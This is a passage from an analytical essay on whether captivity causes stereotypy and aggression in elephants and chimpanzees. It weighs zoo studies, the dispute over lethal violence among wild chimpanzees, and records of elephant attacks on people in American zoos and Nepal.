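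Another possibility is that bigger yards reduce swaying by giving zoos the room they need to keep elephants in bigger groups. If so, a model that already includes the number of companions will show no further effect of space, even though the zoo couldn't have provided those companions without it. So the final models don't show that a zoo could shrink its yards without making its elephants sway more.

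Critics of zoos also reply that every yard in the project may have been too small for a difference to appear. Atkinson and Lindsay (2022) report in *Expansive, Diverse Habitats Are Vital for the Welfare of Elephants in Captivity* that the elephants had an average of 0.28 hectares. The smallest home range on record for a wild elephant, which people had probably restricted, is 1,000 hectares, over 600 times the area available to the zoo elephant with the most space.

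Studies of other species offer some support for this. Atkinson and Lindsay describe a 2003 study of zoo carnivores by Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason, in which species that range further in the wild showed more stereotypy in zoos and lost more of their infants. Polar bears, which have the largest home ranges, did worst on both measures. Yet enclosure size predicted neither problem. These results could mean that wide-ranging animals need far more room than any zoo gives them, or that they suffer from the lack of something that usually comes with a large range, such as variety or long journeys in search of food.

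Atkinson and Lindsay also cite a British study in which elephants with more outdoor space showed less stereotypy indoors at night. This finding is in tension with their argument that zoo elephants can't respond to differences between yards because all of them are too small. If that argument is right, something other than space must explain the British result. If elephants can respond to those differences, the weak American result is evidence that moderate increases in space don't help much.

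The reply shows that the American data can't rule out a benefit from very large enclosures, a limit Meehan and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show that the benefit exists. Atkinson and Lindsay recommend at least 100 hectares, and their publisher used the report to campaign for an end to elephant-keeping in British zoos, as the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *Zoos unable to meet the complex needs of elephants* explains. Testing the recommendation would require places of that size. The Elephant Sanctuary in Tennessee has 1,240 hectares, but an elephant that moves there from a zoo also gets new companions, food and keepers.

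### Does every zoo chimpanzee behave abnormally?

Researchers have disagreed about how many zoo chimpanzees behave abnormally. Birkett and Newton-Fisher (2011), in *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?*, concluded that abnormal behaviour is "endemic" in zoos and that captivity may be a basic cause of it. Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith (2016), in *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees*, checked this with a larger sample and found abnormal behaviour in 64% of the animals.

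| | Birkett and Newton-Fisher | Jacobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 chimpanzees in 6 American and British zoos | 165 chimpanzees in 26 American zoos |
| Method | Birkett watched each animal for 30 hours | Zoo staff filled in an online questionnaire |
| What counted | Any of 37 behaviours | Six named types, plus anything else that staff thought abnormal |
| Any abnormal behaviour | 100% | 64% |
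| Eating faeces | 83% | 41% |
| Rocking | 53% | Under 10% |
| Effect of rearing | None found | Opposite effects on different behaviours |

Jacobson and colleagues thought that their method would, if anything, overestimate the problem, because a single incident in two years was enough for a chimpanzee to count. The figures for rocking make this hard to believe. If more than half of all zoo chimpanzees rock at some point in 30 hours, staff who had two years to notice should have reported it in more than half of their chimpanzees. Differences between the zoos might explain some of the gap, but more likely staff missed or disregarded the kind of rocking Birkett recorded. The chimpanzees that rocked did so for a median total of two minutes in 30 hours. The questionnaire also asked about "sustained" swaying, which would exclude many brief episodes.

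A longer list of abnormal behaviours also makes it more likely that a given animal will show at least one, and Birkett and Newton-Fisher's list included clapping, spitting, tossing the head and mating with a close relative. Both headline figures could therefore be right, because nearly every zoo chimpanzee may do something odd when watched closely for long enough, while a third may do nothing that their keepers think worth reporting.

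Neither percentage is a good measure of how badly the animals are affected. The median chimpanzee in Birkett's sample spent 4.4% of its time on abnormal behaviour, or under three minutes an hour, but one spent 62.4%. A survey that records only whether a behaviour ever happened puts those two animals in the same category.

To show that captivity is responsible, researchers need to compare captive chimpanzees with free ones. Newton-Fisher had watched wild chimpanzees in Uganda for 1,023 hours and recorded none of the 37 behaviours, while the average zoo chimpanzee performed one about every 40 minutes. Other researchers have seen 17 of the 37 in the wild, though rarely. The Ugandan data were unpublished and came from a separate project, so the comparison was not carefully matched, but differences in method are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Something about captivity clearly makes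 these behaviours more common, but this comparison does not show whether the cause is confinement itself or how particular animals grew up.

### Rearing and the problem of eating faeces

Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no difference in abnormal behaviour between chimpanzees born in the wild, raised by their mothers in captivity or raised by people. It also made no difference whether a chimpanzee had come from a laboratory, a home, the entertainment industry or another zoo. They took this as a reason to suspect captivity in general, since animals with such different histories all behaved abnormally.

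The sample was too small to support much confidence in that result, with only nine chimpanzees raised by people and nine born in the wild. Jacobson and colleagues also found that combining different abnormal behaviours could hide an effect of rearing. Chimpanzees that had not grown up with their mothers had 3.18 times the odds of showing abnormal behaviour other than eating faeces (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 7.65). But they seemed less likely to eat faeces, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When the team combined all the behaviours, as Birkett and Newton-Fisher had done, the two patterns partly cancelled out and rearing no longer had a significant effect.

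Odds differ from probabilities. If 40% of mother-reared chimpanzees showed the behaviour, 3.18 times the odds would mean that about 68% of the others did. The behaviour would then be 1.7 times as common among them, which is still a large difference and fits the isolation experiments on monkeys. But rearing, sex and birthplace together accounted for only about 15% of the variation between chimpanzees, so most of it must have come from something else, such as their present conditions, inherited differences or errors in what staff reported.

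Chimpanzees raised by their mothers eat more faeces, and Jacobson and colleagues suspect that they learn it by watching others. Females did it more than males, and young females in the wild also seem to learn more about termite fishing from their mothers than young males do. Chimpanzees in several wild populations also eat faeces, perhaps to get a second chance at digesting hard seeds.

Goldsborough, Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) repertoires of abnormal behaviour*, found further signs of this in 15 chimpanzees at a Dutch zoo. Each animal had its own mix of abnormal behaviours, and close relatives had more similar mixes than other pairs. Relatives also share genes, so this doesn't prove that they learned from one another. But if some abnormal behaviours spread by imitation, a chimpanzee could pick one up without being distressed, and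 the most common abnormal behaviour in zoo chimpanzees would be one of the least useful for judging how they are coping.

Even without it, staff reported abnormal behaviour in 48% of the chimpanzees in the larger survey. The most common of these behaviours was hair-plucking, reported in 32% of the animals, and its connection with distress is also uncertain. Self-injury is much harder to explain as a harmless habit, but staff reported it in fewer than 10%.

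### When the calm animal is worse off

Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, examined whether the animals that sway and rock most are suffering most. They collected studies of farm, laboratory and zoo animals that had measured both this kind of repetitive behaviour, called stereotypy, and some other sign of welfare. About 68% of the situations that caused or increased stereotypy also made welfare worse. But among animals living in the same poor conditions, about 60% of the accounts linked more stereotypy to better welfare, and only about 20% linked it to worse.

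These results are compatible, because stereotypy may be a reasonable guide to which zoo is worse even if it misleads about which elephant in that zoo is worse off. If many elephants sway in a bare yard and few do in a varied one, the bare yard is probably the worse place to live. But an elephant that sways there may be coping better than one that stands in a corner and does nothing.

Mason and Latham suggest four explanations. An animal may get some of the satisfaction of a natural activity by performing part of it, such as walking when there is nowhere to go. Repetition may also be soothing in itself, as chanting is for some people. In both cases, stereotypy would help the animal. Alternatively, the movement may have become an automatic habit, or the animal may have developed trouble stopping any behaviour once it has started. In either case, the movement could continue long after conditions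 improved.

The elephant data fit the idea of a lasting habit fairly well. An elephant's rate of abnormal behaviour in summer predicted its rate in winter, and its daytime rate predicted its rate at night, although its surroundings and company often changed. Greco and colleagues thought that semi-permanent changes in the brain might be responsible. One of their best predictors was the number of times an elephant had been transferred in its life, so some of the moves may have happened decades earlier. But stable rates could equally reflect persistent problems, such as a bad diet or sore feet, and the study was too short to tell.

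An animal may also show little stereotypy because it has become apathetic. *Time-Budget of Horses Reared for Meat Production* describes horses in crowded pens where they could not move freely. They spent most of the day standing and showed unusually little stereotypy. The researchers suspected apathy but could not check, because they had no record of the postures that distinguish an apathetic horse from a resting one. The monkeys that Harlow's laboratory isolated for longest may have been a similar case.

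Measuring stress hormones doesn't settle whether an animal with stereotypies is chronically stressed. According to *Changes in Stereotypies*, such animals usually have no increase in cortisol, because their difficulties are long-term. Hildebrand and Zaleśny's review found more mixed results. Either way, a keeper can't assume that a swaying elephant is chronically stressed.

Stereotypy is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the possible causes of an attack. If an elephant that sways for half the day kills its keeper, the swaying is good reason to think something has been wrong in its life, but an investigator can't tell from it when the problem occurred or whether it was related to the attack.

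### From stereotypy to attacks

None of these studies tested whether animals with more stereotypy attack people more often. Greco and colleagues recorded aggression between elephants, but grouped it with greetings, play and mating as "social contact". The wider project measured stereotypy, health, rest, walking and reproduction, but not attacks. *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Exporting Welfare Findings to Different Animal Subpopulations* notes that Clubb and Mason's 2002 review of elephant welfare covered both stereotypies and aggression towards elephants or people. Listing both as signs of poor welfare doesn't show that the same elephants have both.

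Birkett and Newton-Fisher came closest to recording hostility towards people. One of their 37 abnormal behaviours was "display to human", a stylised threat display that a chimpanzee directs at people. They saw it in four of the 40 animals, between one and seven times each in 30 hours. They did not test whether those four also rocked or plucked their hair more than the others. Anyone testing this with their data would have to exclude the displays from each animal's total for abnormal behaviour, because otherwise threatening people would itself raise the total.

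The result of such a test is also hard to predict. If frustration causes both swaying and attacks, elephants that sway more should attack more. If swaying relieves frustration, the elephants in a bad yard that don't sway might be the more dangerous ones. An elephant that has become helpless may neither sway nor attack. Results may well differ between zoos.

A simple comparison would probably find a link between stereotypy and attacks even if neither affected the other. In the daytime films, stereotypy made up 28.1% of active observations for males and 12.9% for females. Bulls can also be much more dangerous than cows, particularly in musth, and zoos usually keep them apart from other elephants. A list of elephants that have attacked people is therefore likely to include many that sway a lot, simply because it includes many bulls. A useful study would compare elephants of the same sex and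 species and count attacks per hour of contact with people. Because serious attacks are so rare, it would also need to include lunges, charges and blows with the trunk.

Until somebody does this, keepers have no good reason to treat a still elephant as safe. Mason and Latham advise against suppressing the movements without dealing with their cause. Suppressing them might remove something that was helping the elephant to cope, and the zoo would have no evidence that it had made the elephant less likely to attack.

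## Aggression in free and captive animals compared

Researchers can test more directly whether captivity makes animals aggressive by counting aggressive acts among free and captive members of the same species. The best counts cover aggression towards other members of the species, not towards people, but they measure aggression itself rather than swaying or rocking.

### Male elephants in Sri Lanka and in American zoos

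*Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants* (LaDue, Vandercone and colleagues, 2022) compared wild males in Wasgamuwa National Park, Sri Lanka, with males in American zoos. One observer watched a single male at a time, always while he was with at least one other elephant, and recorded every social act. Aggression meant biting, head-butting or pushing another elephant, swinging the trunk at one, or starting a sparring match.

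| | Wild males | Zoo males |
|---|---|---|
| Males watched in groups | 52 | 15 |
| Sessions | 136 | 132 |
| Average length of a session | 12.5 minutes | 58.5 minutes |
| Aggressive acts per hour (standard deviation) | 0.1 (0.9) | 2.0 (4.0) |
| Friendly acts per hour (standard deviation) | 9.9 (13.3) | 11.7 (10.1) |
| Aggression as a share of social behaviour | 0.6% | 6.2% |

The zoo males were aggressive about twenty times as often as the wild males, but the wild rate comes from very little data. The sessions add up to about 28 hours in the wild and 129 hours in zoos. At the unrounded wild rate of 0.09 acts an hour, the observer must have seen only about three aggressive acts in Sri Lanka. A count that small could easily have been two or three times as high in another season. Even then, the wild rate would have been less than a sixth of the zoo rate, so we can be more confident that the rates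 differed than that they differed twentyfold.

The zoo average is uncertain for another reason. Its standard deviation is twice the mean, so aggression must have varied greatly from session to session. With only 15 males, a few aggressive bulls or one badly matched pair could have raised the average a lot.

Standing closer together does not seem to fully explain why zoo elephants clash more. Wild elephants did have plenty of room to avoid a neighbour, since the team treated them as a group if they were within 100 metres of one another and moving or feeding together. But if closeness alone explained the difference, friendly contact should also have been far more common in zoos, and it was only about 18% more common.

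The figures also don't show that zoo bulls hurt one another more. A push counted as much as a bite, and bulls may spar to test their strength without meaning to injure each other.

The most important difference may be that wild elephants choose their company, whereas zoo staff had put the captive groups together. Of the 256 sightings in Wasgamuwa that included adult males, 52% were of a lone male. A wild bull that dislikes his companions can walk away, so the wild rate comes from elephants that were willing to be together.

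The comparison is a poor test of temperament, because the same bull might fight in a zoo but walk away in Sri Lanka. This is less of a problem for critics of captivity, who can reply that being unable to leave is part of what confinement does to an animal. But if being unable to leave causes the fighting, a zoo might reduce it by matching its elephants better or giving them room to separate, without releasing any.

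Selection may also have made zoo bulls look more peaceful than they are. The team watched 26 zoo males, but 11 were never in a group during an observation. If zoos keep their most aggressive bulls alone, the average of 2.0 acts an hour leaves out the animals most likely to fight.

Older males were less aggressive in the wild but more aggressive in zoos. Wild males aged 10 to 15 averaged 0.9 aggressive acts an hour and those over 20 almost none, although this pattern also depends on about three acts. In zoos, the estimated effect of age was barely larger than its standard error, and the whole model explained only about 14% of the variation.

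If the zoo trend is real, it may have more to do with the bulls' social history than with their age. American zoos used to keep most bulls alone, and LaDue and colleagues suggest that some of the older males had little social experience. Younger bulls that grew up in company might then stay peaceful as they age. Researchers would have to follow the same bulls for years to find out, because today's old and young bulls differ in both age and upbringing.

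### Why musth starts earlier in zoos

The study also found that musth begins much earlier in zoos than in the wild. None of the 32 wild males under 20 showed any sign of it. In zoos, the youngest male in musth was 11.7 years old, and nine of the 13 males aged 20 or under showed signs.

The team followed the zoo elephants for 34 months and the wild ones for only five, so it could have missed some wild bulls' musth. But in those five months it saw 17 of the 40 older wild males in musth. If the younger males had come into musth as often and for as long, the team should have seen about 14 of them in musth. Young males may have shorter periods of musth, which are easier to miss, but other field studies have also found that musth starts at about 20.

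LaDue and colleagues offer two explanations for early musth in zoo elephants. Musth takes a lot of energy, and a rich zoo diet may let young males enter it sooner. Zoos may also lack the older males that would suppress it. The orphaned bulls at Pilanesberg fit the second explanation, since they entered musth early without a zoo diet, but they were African elephants, not Asian.

The age at which musth starts seems to depend on how a bull lives, which complicates the distinction between evolved disposition and captivity as causes of aggression. If a 12-year-old zoo bull in musth attacks another elephant, his keepers could correctly blame musth, but captivity could still be the reason he was in musth at 12.

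Early musth doesn't explain the extra aggression in this study, because musth did not predict aggression towards other elephants in either population. Musth may matter more for attacks on people.

### Killings among wild chimpanzees

Wild chimpanzees kill one another, so the wild elephants do not show that free animals are generally peaceful. Of the 152 killings that Wilson and colleagues collected, researchers saw 58, inferred 41 from evidence such as a body with many bite wounds, and suspected 53, for example because a healthy animal had disappeared. The records cover a combined 426 years of watching chimpanzee communities.

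The team used three measures of human impact: whether researchers had regularly fed the community, the size of the protected area it lived in, and a disturbance score from 5 to 20. The score combined habitat damage, harassment, hunting, how used to people the animals were when the study began, and whether people had eliminated major predators. Each site's director scored the site without knowing the other directors' scores.

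The team then compared 16 statistical models and gave each a weight, which can be read as the probability that it was the best of the 16. The model with only the number of adult males and population density had a weight of 0.40, and the model with all three measures of human impact had 0.059. The ratio of these weights is the 6.8 mentioned earlier.

That ratio overstates the support for the idea that people cause the killing. In the human-impact model, chimpanzees killed less often where researchers had fed them and where the disturbance score was higher, so the little support this model had came partly from patterns that contradict the hypothesis.

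Averaged across the models, ten more adult males would roughly double a community's expected number of killings (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.5 times). But only density had a clear effect when the team left out Ngogo, which had unusually many males and killings, and only the number of males did when the team added suspected killings. We therefore can't be sure whether density or the number of males matters more. Human impact had no clear effect in any version of the analysis.

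The attacks also don't look like outbursts by stressed or frustrated animals. Males made up 92% of the attackers, and in killings between communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. Most of the victims were outsiders whom the attackers rarely met, whereas a frustrated animal should attack whoever is nearest.

Bonobos are a further problem for the human-impact hypothesis. The team found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities, and it happened at a site where nobody had fed the bonobos. They found none at Wamba, where researchers had fed the bonobos and the disturbance score was high. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* has since reported a case between bonobo groups, but such violence still seems far rarer in bonobos than in chimpanzees. If human interference were enough to make apes kill, it is unclear why it would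 affect chimpanzees so much more than bonobos.

### Did people provoke the killings?

Power (1991) argued in *The Egalitarians, Human and Chimpanzee* that undisturbed chimpanzees live peacefully in open groups without a hierarchy. She thought that researchers at Gombe and Mahale, two parks in Tanzania, had made the chimpanzees there violent by feeding them.

Power's explanation is a version of the frustration mechanism. According to Moore's (1992) review of *The Egalitarians*, she blamed the way people controlled the extra food rather than the food itself, which to a chimpanzee is like another tree full of fruit. At Gombe, people shut bananas in boxes, and at Mahale they handed out sugarcane one piece at a time, so hungry chimpanzees had to wait for a person to let them eat. She thought the resulting fights became routine, the chimpanzees lost the social skills to deal with strangers, and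 hostile communities formed.

Moore thought the idea deserved serious attention but that Power had handled the evidence badly. She ignored the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where researchers saw 29 territorial fights in 29 months among chimpanzees they did not feed. He also pointed out that primatologists had already had this argument about langurs, a kind of monkey. Some had blamed infanticide on crowding caused by feeding and deforestation, but most gave up that explanation after seeing data on langurs that nobody fed. Moore joked that somebody would soon see dolphins do something nasty and others would blame the noise of the observer's boat, and in 1998 researchers reported infanticide in one dolphin population.

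Later evidence counts against Power's theory. Wilson and most of his co-authors present it in *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check*, a reply to critics published by the science journalist John Horgan. Chimpanzees had killed at seven of the eight sites where people had never fed them, and the two communities with the highest rates of killing were also unfed. Killings also continued at Mahale and Gombe long after feeding ended there, in 1987 and 2000 respectively. This is weaker evidence, because Power could reply that feeding had permanently changed those communities.

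The same reply includes a finding that partly supports her. In 1974 Richard Wrangham reported that chimpanzees and baboons at Gombe were more aggressive in the feeding area than when they foraged elsewhere. Because he compared the same populations in both settings, differences in temperament between populations can't explain the result. Controlled feeding may well have increased everyday aggression, even though chimpanzees also kill without it.

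Brian Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, thinks that people provoke killings among chimpanzees mainly by increasing competition for food, and that simple scores of human disturbance can't capture how. In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Brian Ferguson Challenges Claim that Chimp Violence is Adaptive*, he gives the example of Budongo in Uganda, where early logging improved the chimpanzees' food supply because the trees that grew back were more productive. Later logging seems only to have harmed the food supply. A four-point scale of habitat damage would treat both periods of logging as the same kind of disturbance.

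Ferguson also noticed that, leaving out infants, 59% of the killings between communities happened in ten years, during two conflicts at Gombe and Ngogo. Those years averaged 1.7 such killings a year, compared with 0.03 in the other 416 years of observation. He concludes that the two conflicts need their own historical explanation.

He is right that a few extreme cases strongly influence a comparison of 18 communities. But we would also expect bursts of killing if chimpanzees kill mainly when they vastly outnumber their opponents. Ngogo had far more chimpanzees than other communities, so its violence fits that explanation too.

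In *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, Ferguson set aside the nine bloodiest years and counted the males past infancy that chimpanzees had killed in the other 417. Nine came from other communities and eight from the killers' own, so the killers' side lost only one fewer male than its rivals. This is a good objection to the theory that chimpanzees evolved to kill outsiders whenever they can do so safely. It is much weaker evidence that people cause the killing, because killings within a community are also violence by free chimpanzees.

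Robert Sussman, an anthropologist at Washington University, told The New York Times that Wilson's team "haven't established lack of human interference" (*Lethal Violence in Chimps Occurs Naturally, Study Suggests*, 2014). He and the primatologist A. R. Halloran developed the point on ProSocial World with the example of the chimpanzees of Tonkolili in Sierra Leone, which live at high density, perhaps because of deforestation that in places is more than 100 kilometres away. They raid crops, villagers hunt them, and a civil war killed many chimpanzees in the region. It is hard to say what disturbance score they should get, or whether taking mangoes from villagers counts as being fed by humans.

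Sussman and Halloran also objected that the team had combined suspected killings with observed ones, but the main analysis left out the suspected ones. They named Goualougo, in the Republic of Congo, as a place where undisturbed chimpanzees live in peace. According to Wilson and colleagues, Goualougo was the least disturbed site, but a neighbouring community had probably killed one of the chimpanzees there, who were themselves suspected of one killing.

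### New evidence from Ngogo

Much of the dispute is now about Ngogo, because it has the highest rate of killing but little obvious disturbance. In *Scale and Geopolitics at Ngogo*, a chapter of his 2023 book, Ferguson denies that the site is untouched. He argues that good food growing in old farm clearings and nearby forest loss raised the number and density of chimpanzees to exceptional levels, and that this led to the killings.

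This objection is serious because Wilson's team treated density as a sign of natural food supply. If people had driven up the density, the team's best model would include a human effect mislabeled as a natural one. The team found no relation between density and its disturbance score, but 18 communities are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the score might miss the effects of farms abandoned decades ago.

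Ferguson's explanation has its own weakness because he counts so many things as disruption. In Horgan's 2025 interview with him, *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, the list includes habitat loss, human diseases, the release of captive chimpanzees, experiments with recorded calls, and climate change. Hardly any African forest is free of all of these. Unless he specifies in advance how much disruption should lead to how much killing, no site could count as evidence against his explanation.

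A recent study makes it more plausible that killing is normal for chimpanzees. The Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008 and then enlarged their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. An infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. The supply of fruit in the forest had not increased, so good harvests are an unlikely explanation.

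If killing brings benefits this large, natural selection could favour it without human influence. But the evidence comes from one community before and after one event, with no similar community for comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. The result also doesn't explain why Ngogo had so many chimpanzees to begin with, which was Ferguson's question.

In the second study, *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, Sandel and colleagues (2026) used 30 years of observations to trace the community's split, which began in 2015 and was complete by 2018. The western group then repeatedly attacked its former companions. By 2024 researchers had documented lethal attacks on seven adult males and 17 infants, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*.

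The only earlier split on record was at Gombe in the 1970s, and critics could blame it on the bananas people fed the chimpanzees there, but nobody had ever fed the Ngogo chimpanzees. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) notes that the cause of the Ngogo split is still unknown. Several adult males who may have linked the two sides had died the year before it began. If their deaths contributed, free animals can become violent when they lose particular companions, as the young bull elephants at Pilanesberg may have.

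Ferguson himself has no doubt that chimpanzees have sometimes killed outsiders without human influence. The remaining disagreement is about how often they do so, but even rare cases are enough to reject the idea that only captive or mistreated chimpanzees kill.

### From human disturbance to captivity

None of this settles whether captivity adds to aggression. Even at the most disturbed site in Wilson's data, the chimpanzees could travel, find their own food and get away from one another, so the chimpanzees at every site may have had too much freedom for an effect of confinement to appear.

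The lack of killings at Bossou, a site people have heavily modified, may also have little to do with human influence. Most victims elsewhere were outsiders, and the Bossou chimpanzees are a small, isolated population, so they have far less opportunity to kill.

A zoo group has no neighbours to raid, so if zoo chimpanzees killed less often than wild ones, the reason could simply be that they couldn't reach the usual victims. A fairer comparison would use only killings within a community. Wilson's team had 37 of these among its firmest cases, or about one for every 11.5 years of watching a community. If the average community had 50 members, that would be one killing per 575 chimpanzee-years. At the same rate, a zoo group of ten would have one about every 58 years.

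To find out whether captivity makes chimpanzees more likely to kill, researchers would need decades of records from many zoos. They would have to count severe wounds as well as deaths, because zoo vets may save animals that would have died in the wild. Keepers can also separate two chimpanzees before a fight turns deadly. But field researchers must miss some killings, while a zoo is unlikely to overlook a body.

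Free chimpanzees have occasionally attacked chimpanzees from captivity. At Mount Assirik in Senegal, wild chimpanzees attacked a group that people were preparing for life in the wild, and the violence forced the project to close. In Conkouati-Douli National Park in the Republic of Congo, resident chimpanzees attacked males that people had released there. These attacks show that chimpanzees can be dangerous even if they have never lived in captivity. They don't show that free chimpanzees are more aggressive in general, because the residents were probably defending their territory.

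The feeding area at Gombe is closer to captivity than anything in Wilson's measures, because people there decided when the chimpanzees could eat. Zoo chimpanzees depend on people for most of their food, and they can't forage elsewhere when they have to wait. If waiting made the Gombe chimpanzees more aggressive, zoo routines could have a similar effect. A zoo could test this by giving its chimpanzees several places to find food throughout the day and counting fights before and after.

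## Records of attacks on people

Zoo bulls clash with one another more often than wild bulls do, but attacks on people matter more to the argument because barriers exist mainly to protect people. Serious attacks are too rare to study by direct observation, so the evidence comes from death records, newspapers and interviews with victims' families, which rarely include any measure of people's exposure to the animals. Orca attacks are not assessed here.

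### Keepers killed by elephants

Elephants killed 17 keepers in the United States between 1976 and 1994, according to *The Changing Face of Elephant Management in the United States* (Priest, 1994). Eight of the keepers died in the last five years of that period, and Priest, who worked for San Diego's zoos, thought the job was becoming more dangerous. It may have been, but even if a death had been equally likely in every year, there would have been about a 7% chance of eight or more of the 17 deaths falling in the last five years.

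Some of these deaths did not result from attacks. In January 1991 an Asian cow elephant at the San Diego Wild Animal Park stepped on a keeper, Pam Orsi, and killed her. Priest describes this as an accident. A calm elephant can kill somebody this way, so a list of deaths is a poor measure of aggression. A list of charges, blows and near misses would be better, but nobody had compiled one.

Japanese records show that working routines strongly affect who gets hurt. Ban, Nogami and Takami (2022), in *Accidental injuries and deaths due to animals at Japanese zoos*, searched about 72 years of articles in five newspaper databases. They found 107 accidents at 54 zoos, involving animals of all kinds. Of the 122 victims, 25 died, 50 were seriously injured and 39 had minor injuries. The outcome for the other eight was unclear from the reports.

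Most accidents to keepers happened while they were sharing an enclosure with elephants or operating a door to a big cat's enclosure. Keepers don't normally share a yard with a tiger, so a tiger can reach them only when a door fails or somebody makes a mistake with it. Elephants had far more opportunity to attack, so their prominence in the record doesn't show that they are as inclined to do so as tigers are. Most injured visitors had entered the enclosure of a bear or some other animal, and there have been no such accidents since the 1990s.

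Newspapers also miss many injuries. Thirty-nine minor injuries in 72 years would be about one every two years across all of Japan's zoos, which is hard to believe. Ban and colleagues found that keeper accidents had become more frequent in recent years, but newspapers may simply have become more likely to report them.

In *A review of injuries caused by elephants in captivity*, Gore, Hutchins and Ray (2006) supplemented newspaper reports with information from zoo directors, keepers and the European Elephant Group to learn how and why the injuries happened. They warned that these sources differed in quality and detail. The explanations in such records need particular care, because a director who has to explain a keeper's death may prefer to blame the keeper rather than the way the zoo houses its elephants.

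The American zoo association's elephant group, which Priest quotes, attributed most cases of unmanageable elephants to inconsistent handling. This is plausible, since unpredictable treatment seems especially hard on sheep and monkeys. But it is the opinion of people who ran elephant programmes, and it suits zoos to blame a problem they could solve by training staff better.

### Who attacks people in Nepal, and when

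The best record of attacks by free elephants comes from the lowlands and foothills of southern Nepal. In *Patterns and determinants of elephant attacks on humans in Nepal*, Ram, Mondol and colleagues (2021) collected every documented attack from 2000 to June 2020. They started with the files of forest and park offices, which record attacks so they can pay relief to victims' families, then visited each site and interviewed all the affected households. They counted 412 attacks, 274 of them fatal.

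Lone adult bulls or groups of young males made 85% of the elephant attacks on people in Nepal. Herds rarely attacked people, although they also raid crops. Ram and colleagues identified 37 bulls that had made three quarters of the attacks, an average of about eight each. One bull had made 36, the most of any. Most elephants in Nepal have probably never attacked a person.

These 37 bulls may have worse tempers than the others, but they also had far more opportunities to attack people because they kept returning to villages and fields. The team suggests that young males also attack because they have left their families and lack the company that keeps herd animals calm. This resembles the usual account of the orphaned bulls at Pilanesberg. The team also suggests that people may make crop-raiding bulls more aggressive by harassing them.

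If the second suggestion is right, hostile treatment makes even free elephants dangerous. A quarter of the victims were chasing elephants when the attack happened.

| What the victim was doing | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing elephants | 103 | 25% |
| Travelling | 81 | 20% |
| Sleeping or working at home | 66 | 16% |
| Collecting forest products | 65 | 16% |
| Guarding crops | 39 | 9% |
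| Grazing livestock | 26 | 6% |
| Defecating outdoors | 21 | 5% |
| Other | 11 | 3% |

The study includes only encounters that ended in an attack, so we can't use it to tell whether chasing elephants provokes attacks. We would also need to know how often people chase elephants without being hurt. If villagers chase elephants every night of the harvest, 103 attacks in 20 years might be few.

Ram and colleagues compared elephant attacks that killed people with those that only injured them. The odds of death were about three times as high when people had used firecrackers or drums, and also when the victim was drunk. The odds were less than a fifth as high when people had used fire. Ram and colleagues conclude that human behaviour was a major cause of the attacks, but these results concern only the severity of attacks, so they don't show what made the elephants attack.

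The attacks mostly happened when people and elephants were likely to meet. They peaked from September to December, when the rice is ready and elephants come into the fields, and were rarest in the months before the monsoon, when the fields are empty. In villages, most happened between seven and nine in the evening. In forests, they peaked between four and five in the afternoon, when people are still collecting wood and fodder and elephants have started moving again after the midday heat.

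Musth also seems to matter. Families said the elephant was in musth in 207 attacks and not in musth in 107, and did not know in the other 98. When families gave an answer, then, about two thirds of the attacks involved an elephant in musth. If a bull spent a quarter of the year in musth, which is only an assumption, he would be about six times as likely to attack on a day in musth as on any other day. Families were also sometimes recalling a terrifying event from many years before, and may have decided afterwards that such a violent elephant must have been in musth. Victims were no more likely to die if the elephant was in musth.

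Wild elephants in Nepal have killed people, which is good evidence that elephants don't have to be captive to do so. Critics of captivity could reply that people have disturbed these elephants too, by breaking up their forests with farms and roads and driving them off with firecrackers. But some victims were asleep at home or fetching firewood, so the attacks were probably not all responses to immediate provocation.

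### Comparing the death rates

The rates below are rough calculations from published counts, not published rates. Each is the number of deaths in one place divided by the number of elephants there. An elephant-year is one elephant living for one year.

| | United States, 1976–1994 | Nepal, 2000 to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 17 keepers | 274 people |
| Elephants | 307 | 200 |
| Years | 18 | 20.5 |
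| Elephant-years | 5,526 | 4,100 |
| Deaths per 1,000 elephant-years | 3 | 67 |

By these figures, a wild elephant in Nepal was about 22 times as likely to kill someone in a given year as a captive elephant in America. This difference does not show that captivity calms elephants.

The death counts and the elephant counts don't cover exactly the same elephants. The 307 American elephants lived in zoos that belonged to the national association, while the 17 keepers died anywhere in the country, so the true American rate was probably lower than 3. But the 17 deaths include only keepers. Nepal had just over 50 elephants in the 1990s and reached 200 only around 2020. Dividing by an average of 130 would raise its rate to about 100. But elephants also cross into Nepal from India, and attacks are concentrated where they cross. Eastern Nepal has only about 35 resident elephants but 43% of the attacks.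 If deaths follow the same pattern, leaving out the east would lower the rate to about 46. Nepal's rate remains far higher than the American rate after any of these corrections.

The elephants' sex makes a much bigger difference. Only 44 of the 307 American elephants were male, and keepers stayed away from many of them. In San Diego, nobody had shared a space with the two bulls for several years because of the risk. In Nepal, only 24 of the deaths definitely involved elephants that were not bulls. If half of Nepal's elephants are female, that is about 12 deaths per 1,000 elephant-years, or four times the American rate instead of 22 times.

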